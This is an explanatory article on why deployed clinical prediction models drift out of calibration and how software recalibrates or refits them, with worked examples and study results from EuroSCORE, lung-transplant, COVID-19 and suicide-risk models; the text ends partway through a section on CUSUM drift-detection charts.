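# Human clinical judgement in the automated recalibration of deployed prediction models

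## What calibration is and why deployed models lose it

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or future event. Hospitals use these models to estimate risks such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), death in intensive care, and readmission after an operation. The estimates tend to become less accurate over time because patients, treatments and record-keeping change while the formula stays the same. Software can correct a model automatically using recent outcomes, but those outcomes do not explain why the change occurred. Doctors and nurses sometimes know the reason, and sometimes know it early, but they can also be mistaken. Some statistics are needed to decide how much their judgement should count in correcting a model, and at which step.

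Many clinical models are logistic regressions. A toy one for death after heart surgery might use two facts, the patient's age and whether the operation is an emergency (1 for yes, 0 for no):

log-odds of death = −4 + 0.05 × (age − 60) + 1 × emergency

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds (or logit) are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 60-year-old with a planned operation has log-odds of −4, which converts to a risk of 1.8%. An 80-year-old emergency patient has log-odds of −4 + 1 + 1 = −2, or a risk of about 12%, where the first 1 comes from 20 extra years at 0.05 each and the second from the emergency. The −4 is the intercept, which sets the general level of risk, and the 0.05 and the emergency's 1 are coefficients, the weights of the predictors. Real models use more predictors, and some are random forests or neural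 networks, which have no such simple formula, but they also produce a predicted risk.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Its usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers call the AUROC or the c-statistic. If every patient who had the event is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who had the event had the higher predicted risk. Random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

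The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUC even when all its probabilities are badly wrong. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a heart-attack model whose probabilities are all 20 times too low. The error doesn't change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. But a patient whose true risk is 40% is told it is 2%, and misses preventive treatment that would have helped.

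The toy model can fail in the same way. Suppose better care halves everyone's odds of dying. The emergency patient's true risk is now about 6% and the planned patient's about 0.9%, but the formula still gives 12% and 1.8%. This may not matter when the model is used only to order a worklist, but it does when a decision depends on a risk threshold. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, the doctor will suggest biopsies to many men who do not need them.

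### Measures of miscalibration

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) divides the number of observed events by the number the model predicted. The predicted number is the sum of the individual risks, so four patients with risks of 5%, 10%, 25% and 60% add up to one expected event. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for death from COVID-19 in hospital, which had a pooled O:E of 0.65 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, or about two deaths for every three predicted.

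O:E is easy to compute but can miss miscalibration. A model that predicts too low a risk for the sickest patients and too high a risk for the healthiest can still have a perfect O:E of 1. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, call it a crude measure because it may conceal drift within the range of risk that matters clinically.

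The calibration intercept and slope come from fitting a second, very small logistic regression to the outcomes, with the model's own prediction as the only predictor:

logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit(predicted risk)

Perfect calibration on this measure means α = 0 and β = 1. A negative intercept α means that the model overestimates risk, and a positive one means that it underestimates risk. A slope β below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, or too near 0 and 100%, while a slope above 1 means that they are not spread out enough. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%, and patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%. The COVID-19 model's pooled slope was 0.50, so its predictions were too extreme as well as too high overall.

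Papers estimate the calibration intercept, α, in two ways and do not always make clear which one they used. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* fixes the slope, β, at 1 before estimating α, so that α measures only the overall level of risk. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* estimates α and β together. The two methods can give quite different intercepts when the slope is far from 1.

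The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a prediction of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the patient has the event and 0.81 if not. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a rise does not show which got worse. It also depends heavily on how common the event is. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, built a model of death after surgery in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Its Brier score was 0.009, which is close to zero largely because only 1.1% of patients died. Predicting 1.1% for every patient would have scored about 0.011. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) lists a scaled version of the score that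 includes this comparison with an uninformative model.

### The kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. It comes in several kinds, which often occur together.

The patient mix can change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial tool, after nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, name the new case mix as a possible cause. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short, so the nurses' complaint alone does not prove that the model had lost accuracy.

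The outcome can become more or less common. In the VA data, unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery fell from 9.3% of cases in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. A model that learned the 2013 rate will tend to predict too many readmissions unless its predictors account for the fall.

The relation between a predictor and the outcome can change over time. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, analysed 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. In the earliest fifth of admissions, the odds of dying were 2.99 times as high for patients who arrived with circulatory failure as for those who arrived without it. In the latest fifth, they were 4.80 times as high. The change remained after the researchers adjusted for the recorded patient mix and for which hospitals were contributing,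 though they warn that some unrecorded difference in severity could still explain it.

Measurement and coding can change, or differ between the place where a model was developed and the place where it is used. Swaminathan and colleagues give the example of family history of prostate cancer. Research staff follow a protocol and record even a harmless cancer in an elderly second-degree relative, whereas doctors in ordinary practice tend to note family history only when it is remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a young brother. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in the clinic than in the study. Changes of this sort do not always produce a detectable data shift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that two hospitals moved to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, without one. At another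 hospital, a change in how many D-dimer and BNP tests doctors ordered (blood tests for clots and for heart failure) was enough to produce a shift.

Real data don't always fit these categories neatly. In the Polish registry, high blood pressure was associated with lower odds of death in the earliest period (an odds ratio of 0.85) and with higher odds afterwards. The relation between predictor and outcome appears to have changed, probably because the recorded diagnosis came to cover a less select group. The share of patients with that diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 61.1% over the same years, and Liberski and colleagues think it implausible that the disease reversed its effect in a decade. The terms for these changes are also applied inconsistently. Machine-learning papers use "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in their relation to the outcome. *Considerations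 for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* classifies the pandemic's effect on hospital census models as concept drift, although it describes sicker patients coming in and milder ones staying away, which is a change in the inputs.

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. If doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the event, the recorded outcomes no longer match a prediction that may have been right. This effect, called treatment feedback, makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated.

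### Why no model is ever finally validated

Developers normally test a model before anyone uses it. Internal validation uses patients from the population the model was developed on, and external validation uses patients from another place or a later time. A model that passes external validation is often called "validated" from then on. Van Calster and colleagues argue against using the word this way. Patient populations vary from place to place, measurements vary, and both change over time, so one external validation shows only how the model performed in one setting at one time.

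The argument has force because the variation is so large, though something like it is strictly true of any finding about the world. For the COVID-19 model, the 95% prediction interval for O:E in a new setting ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital adopting it could therefore find that it predicted anything from about four times as many deaths as occurred to just over half as many. Discrimination also gets worse in new settings, though less dramatically. The median c-statistic of 104 cardiovascular models was 0.76 in the data they came from and 0.64 in outside data, and about a third of that drop occurred because the outside patients were more alike. The c-statistic of a deep-learning model for hip fracture on X-rays fell from 0.78 to 0.52, barely better than chance, when researchers compared patients with similar characteristics and similar hospital circumstances, including the make of scanner.

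Van Calster and colleagues propose validating a model locally before use, then monitoring and updating it. This is good advice for a large hospital, but validation takes many patients. As a rule of thumb, it needs 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, which at a mortality of 2.8% means roughly 3,600 to 7,100 operations. Swaminathan and colleagues object that the United States has about 5,000 hospitals with an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and that nobody will run 5,000 separate studies of a sepsis model. They would rather look for the causes of miscalibration, because other hospitals can use what one hospital finds.

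### EuroSCORE: a decade of drift

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, dates from 1999 and was built from a database of 19,030 patients. In *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012) followed a later version, the logistic EuroSCORE, through 317,292 operations in a British and Irish registry from 2001 to 2011. The model already overpredicted mortality at the start, when the average prediction was 5.6% and observed mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% and observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) fell from about 0.73 to 0.37.

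Predicted mortality rose because patients grew older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Observed mortality fell as anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may also have made surgeons more willing to take on risky patients. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the growing gap between predicted and observed deaths.

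Calibration continued to drift after 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, which covers British operations from 2002 to 2016, reports that the average logistic EuroSCORE of patients in their seventies rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while their mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

A new model, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012. It too overestimated risk in the Netherlands, where *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) reports O:E ratios between 0.50 and 0.95 for three-month periods from 2013 to 2019, across 103,404 operations. In Bogotá it underestimated risk. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports a predicted mortality of 3.1% for operations between 2019 and early 2026, but 7.9% of patients died. The Bogotá ratio shows no significant trend over the years, so the error there reflects a difference of place rather than drift. The centre took seven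 years to accumulate 117 deaths, just enough for the rule of thumb. The EuroSCORE group expects that its second model may become outdated and has begun work on a third.

Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that whether a falling O:E is a fault depends on how the model is used. For a hospital tracking whether its care is improving, an O:E of 0.37 against a fixed old standard is good news, and updating the model would hide the improvement. But a surgeon who used the same model to tell a patient the odds would quote a risk nearly three times too high.

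Models built with newer methods also lose calibration. VA researchers built models of acute kidney injury on 2003 data, using logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and tested them on patients up to 2012. All of them increasingly overestimated the risk, while their c-statistics stayed around 0.75. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses triage data to predict which children in the emergency department of Perth Children's Hospital will need admission. They ran it through historical records as if it were live. Without retraining, its AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average error in the number of beds needed per day rose from 2.73 to 10.6, in a department that admits about 38 children a day. The model predicted too few admissions,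 so wards relying on it would have been short of beds.

How much repair a model needs depends on what has drifted. When Liberski and colleagues fitted a mortality model to earlier admissions and applied it to later ones, the slopes stayed between 0.99 and 1.19 and the AUC remained stable. In the last period, though, the intercept was −0.204, with predicted mortality of 44.4% against an observed 40.5%. The predictors' relative weights still worked, but the predicted risks were too high overall. Recalibration can fix this kind of error because it adjusts the model's output without changing those weights. The data came from one region, however, and the number of contributing units fell from 29 to 15 over that time, so drift may not always be this simple.

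### The stages of an updating pipeline

The VA surgery study shows what an automatic pipeline looks like from end to end. Software tracked calibration continuously and a drift detector raised an alert when it worsened. The detector also picked out a window of recent cases, and a statistical test then chose between keeping the model and applying one of three corrections of increasing flexibility, with a preference for the smallest. Over ten simulated years the mortality model got two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Every step followed a rule. In a working hospital, a person could step in at any of these points:

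1. Collect outcomes. The hospital links each stored prediction to what then happened to the patient. This takes time (the outcome delay), at least 30 days for a 30-day readmission. People who know the records can say whether a code has changed its meaning, or whether patients are turning up at a different hospital and so vanishing from the count.
2. Detect drift. Software compares predictions with outcomes and raises an alarm. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that users may spot a failing tool before the monitor does. People can also explain an alarm. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the number of patients that staff had to screen to find one at risk of suicidal behaviour jumped from a monthly median of 19 to 136 in February 2021. The hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and in the original group the figure was still 22.
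3. Produce a candidate model. Software fits an updated version that is not yet in use. Someone has to choose, in advance or on the spot, which recent patients it learns from and how much of the model may change.
4. Decide. The candidate waits at a review gate until a rule or a person accepts it, rejects it or asks for more data. *A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes a mixture: regular O:E checks, recalibration whenever the ratio drifts 20% from its reference value, and an accountable clinical lead with a route for escalating problems. Nobody has tested this on drifting data, and the choice of 20% matters. The Polish model's O:E in its last period was 0.91, which would not have set off the alarm if the reference were 1.
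5. Deploy. The new version replaces the old one, and clinicians need to hear about it, because the same patient may now get a different number. The surgical risk calculator of the American College of Surgeons displays a banner about recent updates and asks users to report concerns, which then feed back into the monitoring. Where a vendor owns the model, the licence may forbid the hospital to recalibrate it at all, and the staff who notice a problem can then only switch the tool off or wait for the vendor's next release.

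## How software updates a model

Software can produce a candidate model by changing one number in the old model, two numbers, all the coefficients, or the list of predictors. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error, but they require estimating more numbers from the same recent patients. When there are few such patients, the new numbers can be worse than the old ones.

### Changing the intercept and the slope

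The smallest update moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, a:

logit(new risk) = a + logit(old risk)

Suppose a model predicted an average risk of 10% for recent patients, but 15% of them had the event. The log-odds of 10% are −2.197 and the log-odds of 15% are −1.735, so a is about 0.46. A patient whose old risk was 30% had log-odds of −0.85. Adding 0.46 gives −0.39, which is a risk of about 40%. A patient's risk of 2% rises to about 3%. The order of patients by risk doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same.

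The subtraction is an approximation that underestimates the size of *a* when patients' risks vary widely. Software therefore usually sets *a* to the calibration intercept, estimated from the recent patients with the slope fixed at 1.

The shortcut is still useful where a hospital knows its event rate but has no linked outcomes. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a web tool that estimates, before the laboratory culture is back, how likely a patient's infection is to resist an antibiotic. An outside hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the tool shifts every prediction by the difference in log-odds between that rate and the one in the training data. The shifted risks are reliable only if resistant infections have the same mix of patient features at both places, and susceptible infections do too.

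An intercept update also can't fix an error that differs between low-risk and high-risk patients. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the event 10% of the time, while patients at 40% have it 40% of the time. Any single shift that corrects the 5% group will spoil the 40% group. Software then has to estimate two numbers:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

In this case b is about 0.71 and a is about −0.12. A predicted risk of 5% rises to 10%, 40% stays the same, and 80% falls to 70%. Every risk below 40% goes up even though a is negative, so a means little without b. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits this formula separately for each diagnosis. This can change the risk order of patients with different diagnoses, but not of patients who share one, as long as b is positive.

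### Refitting and adding predictors

The toy heart-surgery model had log-odds of −4 + 0.05 × (age − 60) + 1 × emergency. An intercept update changes only the −4. An intercept-and-slope update also multiplies the 0.05 and the 1 by the same factor. Refitting re-estimates all three numbers from new data, so the weight of an emergency can fall while the weight of age stays the same.

Recalibration can't separate patients who had the same original prediction, however much data there is. An 80-year-old with a planned operation and a 60-year-old emergency patient both have predicted log-odds of −3, or a risk of 4.7%. If emergency surgery becomes safer, their predictions should differ. But recalibration works only from the old prediction, so it will always give both patients the same new one. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) formalises this argument and concludes that such errors call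 for retraining or new information. Recalibration would not have been enough for the paediatric admission model in Perth either, because it could not have restored the lost ranking of patients.

A model does not always need refitting when its predictors' associations with the outcome change. In the Polish intensive care registry, Liberski and colleagues found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras, but the changes partly cancelled out, and the fitted model needed only a shift in its general level. They call this level drift and distinguish it from structural drift, in which the coefficients change so much that shifting the intercept cannot restore agreement.

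Software can also add a predictor, such as a new blood marker, but often only a small sample of patients has had the new test. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst, 2016) found that re-estimating all the coefficients on such a sample led to overfitting, in which the model learned chance patterns and its predictions for new patients were too extreme. Methods that re-estimated only a few coefficients, or moved the new ones towards cautious values, overfitted less. Pooling the old and new patients and imputing the missing marker values consistently gave good models.

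Published advice generally follows this ladder. *Learning from drops*, a review of liquid biopsy models in cancer, recommends recalibration when ranking is intact and wider revision when the predictors' effects differ substantially. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* adds that simple recalibration often improves calibration about as much as more complex revision if the model still ranks well. *Simple dichotomous updating methods improved the validity of polytomous prediction models* (van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2013) reached a similar view for models with several possible outcomes. Rebuilding these models was unstable, though the paper allowed that it might be sensible with larger samples.

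### Letting a test choose the method

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, proposed a way for software to decide how far up the ladder to go. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out the steps for models with several outcomes, and for a yes-or-no outcome they are:

1. Refit the model on the recent patients and compare it with the original. If the refitted model doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
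2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with an intercept update. If refitting isn't significantly better than that, use the intercept update.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with an intercept-and-slope update. Use the refitted model only if it wins here too.

Each comparison is a likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the recent outcomes are under the refitted model. The more extra coefficients refitting involves, the larger the improvement has to be.

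An example in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* shows how the intermediate steps can prevent overfitting. A direct test of a revised model against the original gave a significant result, but the revised model had overfitted, with a calibration slope of 0.86 at internal validation. The closed procedure instead selected an intercept update, which did not overfit.

A significance test doesn't show whether the chosen update will work well for the next patients. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* argues that software must check an updated model on new data, because fitting the update removes the errors that a check on the same patients would look for. A simulation in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) includes a rule that recalibrates the intercept and slope if a test detects miscalibration, then tests again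 and raises a flag reading "recalibration insufficient" if the misfit persists. In a hospital, a flag like that could be used to call in a person.

### Schedules, triggers and windows

Software also needs a rule for when to update a model. It can update on a schedule, such as every quarter, or when a drift detector triggers an update because performance has crossed some limit. The software learns from a set of recent patients, called the window. A sliding window has a fixed length, so each new batch of patients replaces the oldest.

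Triggered updates tend to cluster. In the VA surgery study, Davis and colleagues report that two of the readmission model's six updates came in 2014 and two in 2020, with none in the three years after that. A yearly schedule would probably have reacted late in the years that needed several updates and changed the model for little reason in years that needed none. The updates stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, while the readmission model recovered both. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises another VA study, on kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation. In that study, a triggered system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice over six years, and achieved superior calibration.

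Few models in use are updated. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that hospitals or clinics had put into practice and found that seven (13%) had been updated afterwards. Four were recalibrated, two had predictors deleted, and no method was given for the other. Most of what researchers know about repeated updating therefore comes from replaying old records as if they were arriving live.

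### The lung transplant comparison

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The United States uses one-year survival to help allocate donor lungs and to judge transplant programmes, but the allocation score, adopted in 2005, had been updated only twice, in 2010 and 2015.

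They fitted a logistic regression with 15 parameters to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died within a year. They then divided 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, when mortality was 13.2%, into 24 quarters. In each quarter they tested the current model on that quarter's patients, then updated it on the same patients for use in the next quarter. They also tried longer gaps between updates, and longer windows that mixed old patients with new ones. The last column of the table shows results from updating every quarter on a window of eight quarters, while the other columns use the latest quarter alone.

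| Strategy | Updates | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope | Slope with an eight-quarter window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.635 |
| Intercept only | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.803 |
| Intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.917 |
| Refit | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.761 |

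Refitting every quarter made the predictions nearly meaningless as probabilities. The calibration slope was 0.021 and the intercept was −1.835, so patients with a predicted risk of 1% had an actual risk of about 12.7%, and patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 13.8%.

The reason is mostly that each quarter had too few deaths. There were about 60 among 456 patients, or four for each of the 15 parameters. With so few, chance differences in a handful of patients can change a coefficient drastically, and those differences won't carry over to the next quarter. In 7 of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine (a marker of kidney function) that the model used as a predictor, so there was no data from which to estimate its coefficient. Other rare predictors may have pushed some predicted risks close to 0 or 100%, which would help to explain why the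 slope was so low. Recalibration estimated only one or two numbers from the same 60 deaths.

Closed testing didn't prevent the problem. Using one quarter's data at a time, it kept the current model 12 times, recalibrated it 7 times and refitted it 5 times. The five refits were apparently enough to ruin the slope, since each stayed in place until the next update. With small samples, the test can miss a real need for change, and any refitted model it selects is unreliable.

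Refitting improved greatly with more data. With a window of eight quarters, it reached a Brier score of 0.113 and an AUC of 0.602, about the same as recalibration, but it never did better. The length of the window hardly affected recalibration. Recalibration also requires only the old predictions and the outcomes, so hospitals that want to update a shared model don't have to exchange every patient's data.

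Giving every patient the same risk of 13.2% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.115. Never updating and refitting every quarter both scored worse than that, and the best strategies scored only slightly better. With an AUC of about 0.60, the model could barely rank patients by risk. The study is good evidence about correcting a general level of risk from few deaths, but weaker evidence about updating models whose ranking is worth preserving.

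The replay also ignored the delay in observing outcomes. One-year survival takes a year to observe, but the replay used each quarter's outcomes to update the model for the next quarter. A real programme would have been about a year behind.

### The self-updating COVID-19 models in New York

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) criticised the lung study for this and built the delay into their own system. They used records of 34,912 patients admitted with COVID-19 to Northwell Health's 12 hospitals in and around New York City between March 2020 and April 2022. They developed models of 28-day survival on 7,346 patients from the first weeks of the pandemic, tested them on 1,889 patients at a hospital left out of development, and then ran them on 25,677 later admissions.

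The three kinds of model, each limited to six predictors, were a custom regression that Northwell used as its survival calculator, an ordinary logistic regression, and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. The integrated calibration index (ICI) measured calibration as the average gap between predicted and actual risk. Without updates, the calculator's ICI rose from 0.047 at the left-out hospital to 0.119 in the later patients, an average error of about 12 percentage points. Its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.758. Survival had risen from 77.0% to 89.1%, so a model from the first wave predicted far too many deaths.

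The updating system checked the latest 2,000 patients each time 500 new ones arrived, and it updated the model if the ICI was above 0.03. It did not apply the new version until the 28-day follow-up had passed. Every method worked:

| Method | ICI, survival calculator | ICI, logistic regression | ICI, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
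| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Refit, same predictors | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Refit, predictors chosen again | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

Refitting did not fail here, probably because there were enough deaths. At the later patients' average mortality, a window of 2,000 patients would contain about 220 deaths. With six predictors and an intercept to estimate, that is about 30 deaths per parameter, compared with four in the lung study. But refitting brought no clear benefit, and choosing the predictors afresh lowered the boosted trees' AUC from 0.762 to 0.736. Levy and colleagues preferred recalibration because it needs fewer patients. They also estimated the effect on decisions by weighing patients correctly identified as likely to die against false alarms. Over a wide range of decision thresholds, using the old models was worse than applying the best single decision to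 every patient, and updating generally made the models useful again.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of updating somewhat. Levy and colleagues describe the later patients as a prospective cohort, but they ran the updates on stored records. They also chose the window and the trigger by rerunning the simulation up to November 2021, which includes much of the period they reported on. The gap between 0.119 and 0.016 is too large for this to explain, but a hospital setting up such a system in April 2020 would not have known the best settings.

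### How many new outcomes an update needs

A newer comparison directly varied the amount of data used for updating. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) fitted a score with 14 predictors to a 2015 survey of American high-school students and applied it to the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Across the five surveys, 68,682 students answered the question about suicide attempts, and 6,855 reported at least one in the past year. For each later survey, the researchers updated the score using between 250 and 4,000 students and tested it on other students, repeating the process 50 times.

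With 250 students, only 19 to 27 of whom had made an attempt, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and gave a worse Brier score than no update. An intercept update beat refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. Ma and colleagues also counted how often each method gave close calibration, which they defined as an intercept within 0.10 of zero and a slope between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 students, the intercept update gave close calibration in 76 to 88% of repetitions, depending on the survey, and refitting did in 22 to 70%. With 2,000 students, the intercept update did in 92 to 100%.

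Updating was not always worthwhile. The 2015 score was already well calibrated for 2021, so small updates to it mainly added random error. Using a more recent model did not reliably help either, as only one of the three models built on the preceding survey met the definition of close calibration.

The surveys suited the intercept update unusually well because the old score's slope stayed between 0.993 and 1.013, so only the overall level of predicted risk needed correcting. Students also reported past attempts and their current circumstances at the same time, so the score did not predict future attempts, as a deployed model would. The larger studies of suicide models that Ma and colleagues review used health records, and their results differ. In one, with 115,905 predictions, recalibration corrected an early miscalibration. In another, with about 13.1 million visits, the existing model stayed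 stable and annual redevelopment gave no consistent advantage.

### Online Bayesian updating

If small samples make updates erratic, one remedy is to limit each change to what the evidence justifies. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) do this in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, updating the model after every new outcome or small batch. Their method starts with a prior, a bell curve of plausible values for a and b centred on the current ones, and uses Bayes' theorem to shift the curve a little with each outcome. Early on, the prior dominates and predictions barely change. A narrow prior keeps the model close to its original form, while a wide one lets it adapt quickly, and clinical knowledge could in principle inform the choice. The simpler version of the method treats the right correction as constant over time. A second version,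 MarBLR, allows the correction to jump at each step with a preset probability.

The attraction is a mathematical guarantee. It concerns the average loss, where the loss for one patient is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Giving 90% to an event that occurs costs 0.11, and giving it 10% costs 2.30. Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret:

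- Type I regret is how much worse the updated model's average loss is than that of the original model left alone. It measures the harm from updating too eagerly.
- Type II regret is how much worse the average loss is than that of the best series of corrections anyone could have chosen in hindsight. It measures the harm from updating too slowly.

The limit on Type I regret for the simpler version is proportional to (d/T) × log(1 + T/d), where d is the number of parameters being updated and T is the number of patients. Over 500 patients, this expression is 0.022 for two parameters and 0.090 for twelve, so the guarantee weakens as more parameters are updated. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set the allowed loss at 5% of the original model's when recalibrating, but at 10% when also revising the effects of ten patient variables.

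The guarantee holds however the data shift, even if an adversary chooses them, and it doesn't require the original model to perform well. But it covers only average performance over the whole period, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, for instance after a bad refit. It doesn't protect subgroups either. In one simulation, recalibration that ignored group membership left an average calibration error of 0.590 in a group making up 20% of patients and 0.176 in the other 80%. Accounting for group membership reduced the error to 0.498 in the smaller group but raised it to 0.233 in the larger one.

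The most doubtful assumption for a hospital is that the recorded outcomes are correct. In the formal set-up, each patient's true outcome is known before the next patient arrives. If treatment feedback or missed diagnoses distort the outcomes, the method will learn from the distorted data, and the guarantee will still hold, but for the recorded outcomes rather than the true ones. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting until doctors have corrected missed diagnoses, or withholding the prediction for a random subset of patients, though they acknowledge that withholding it is hard to do.

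They tested the method on 108,002 admissions to University of California, San Francisco hospitals from 2012 to 2020, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Calibration error, on an index where zero is perfect, averaged 1.526 for the original model, 0.693 with simple Bayesian recalibration and 0.450 with MarBLR. The AUC stayed at about 0.90. Blending in a second model, which the software refitted regularly on all previous admissions, raised the AUC to about 0.925.

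Refitting clearly added something here that recalibration could not. The original model was trained on only 2,500 admissions with 92 cases, while the refitted one was trained on a growing history. The refitted model alone ranked patients as well as the blend, but its calibration was worse (0.657, against 0.429 for the simpler Bayesian blend).

### What people still have to set

Nobody approved individual updates in any of these systems. People nevertheless made the decisions that governed them, including:

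- The window. Schnellinger and colleagues used between one and eight quarters of patients, and Levy and colleagues used 2,000 patients. A short window follows a sudden change more quickly but contains fewer events.
- The interval. The New York system checked its models every 500 patients, whereas the COPD system updated every 10 admissions.
- The trigger. An ICI of 0.03 set off an update in New York. In the closed testing procedure, the significance level plays this part, and the lung programme's other strategies had no trigger at all.
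- The permitted methods. Feng and colleagues require the user to choose these in advance. For COPD, letting the software revise the effects of age, smoking and previous COPD added almost nothing, while blending in the refitted model helped, and they see no easy way of knowing such things beforehand.
- The wait for outcomes. This was 28 days in New York and would be a year for the lung model.

The right values for settings such as the window length depend on how the next change will happen. If the window was tuned on gradual drift, the model will adapt slowly after a new treatment arrives. A model whose window was tuned on the first waves of a pandemic will change more than necessary in quieter years.

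## How monitoring detects drift and how long it takes

A triggered update can't start until a drift detector raises an alarm. Some detectors compare predictions with outcomes, so they can't detect drift until the outcomes are known. Others use only the patients' data or the predictions, so they are faster but can't detect some of the most important changes.

### Control charts

The simplest detector plots the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) every month and raises an alarm when a point falls outside its control limits, the range expected by chance. If a hospital admits 400 patients a month and the model gives each a 10% risk of death, the model predicts 40 deaths a month. If the model is right, the monthly count will vary around 40 with a standard deviation of 6, the square root of 400 × 0.1 × 0.9. Limits set three standard deviations from 40 are 22 and 58 deaths, or O:E ratios of 0.55 and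 1.45, and a point will fall outside them by chance about once in 370 months.

Limits this wide make the chart insensitive. If mortality rises to 13%, the hospital will see about 52 deaths a month, and the chart will raise an alarm in roughly one month out of six. For an outcome with a 1% risk, the chart is close to useless. The expected number of deaths is 4 a month and the lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no deaths would not raise an alarm.

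The monthly chart also judges each month alone, so five slightly bad months in a row count for nothing. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total instead, adding a score for each patient:

score after a death = ln(R / (1 − p + R × p))

score after a survival = ln(1 / (1 − p + R × p))

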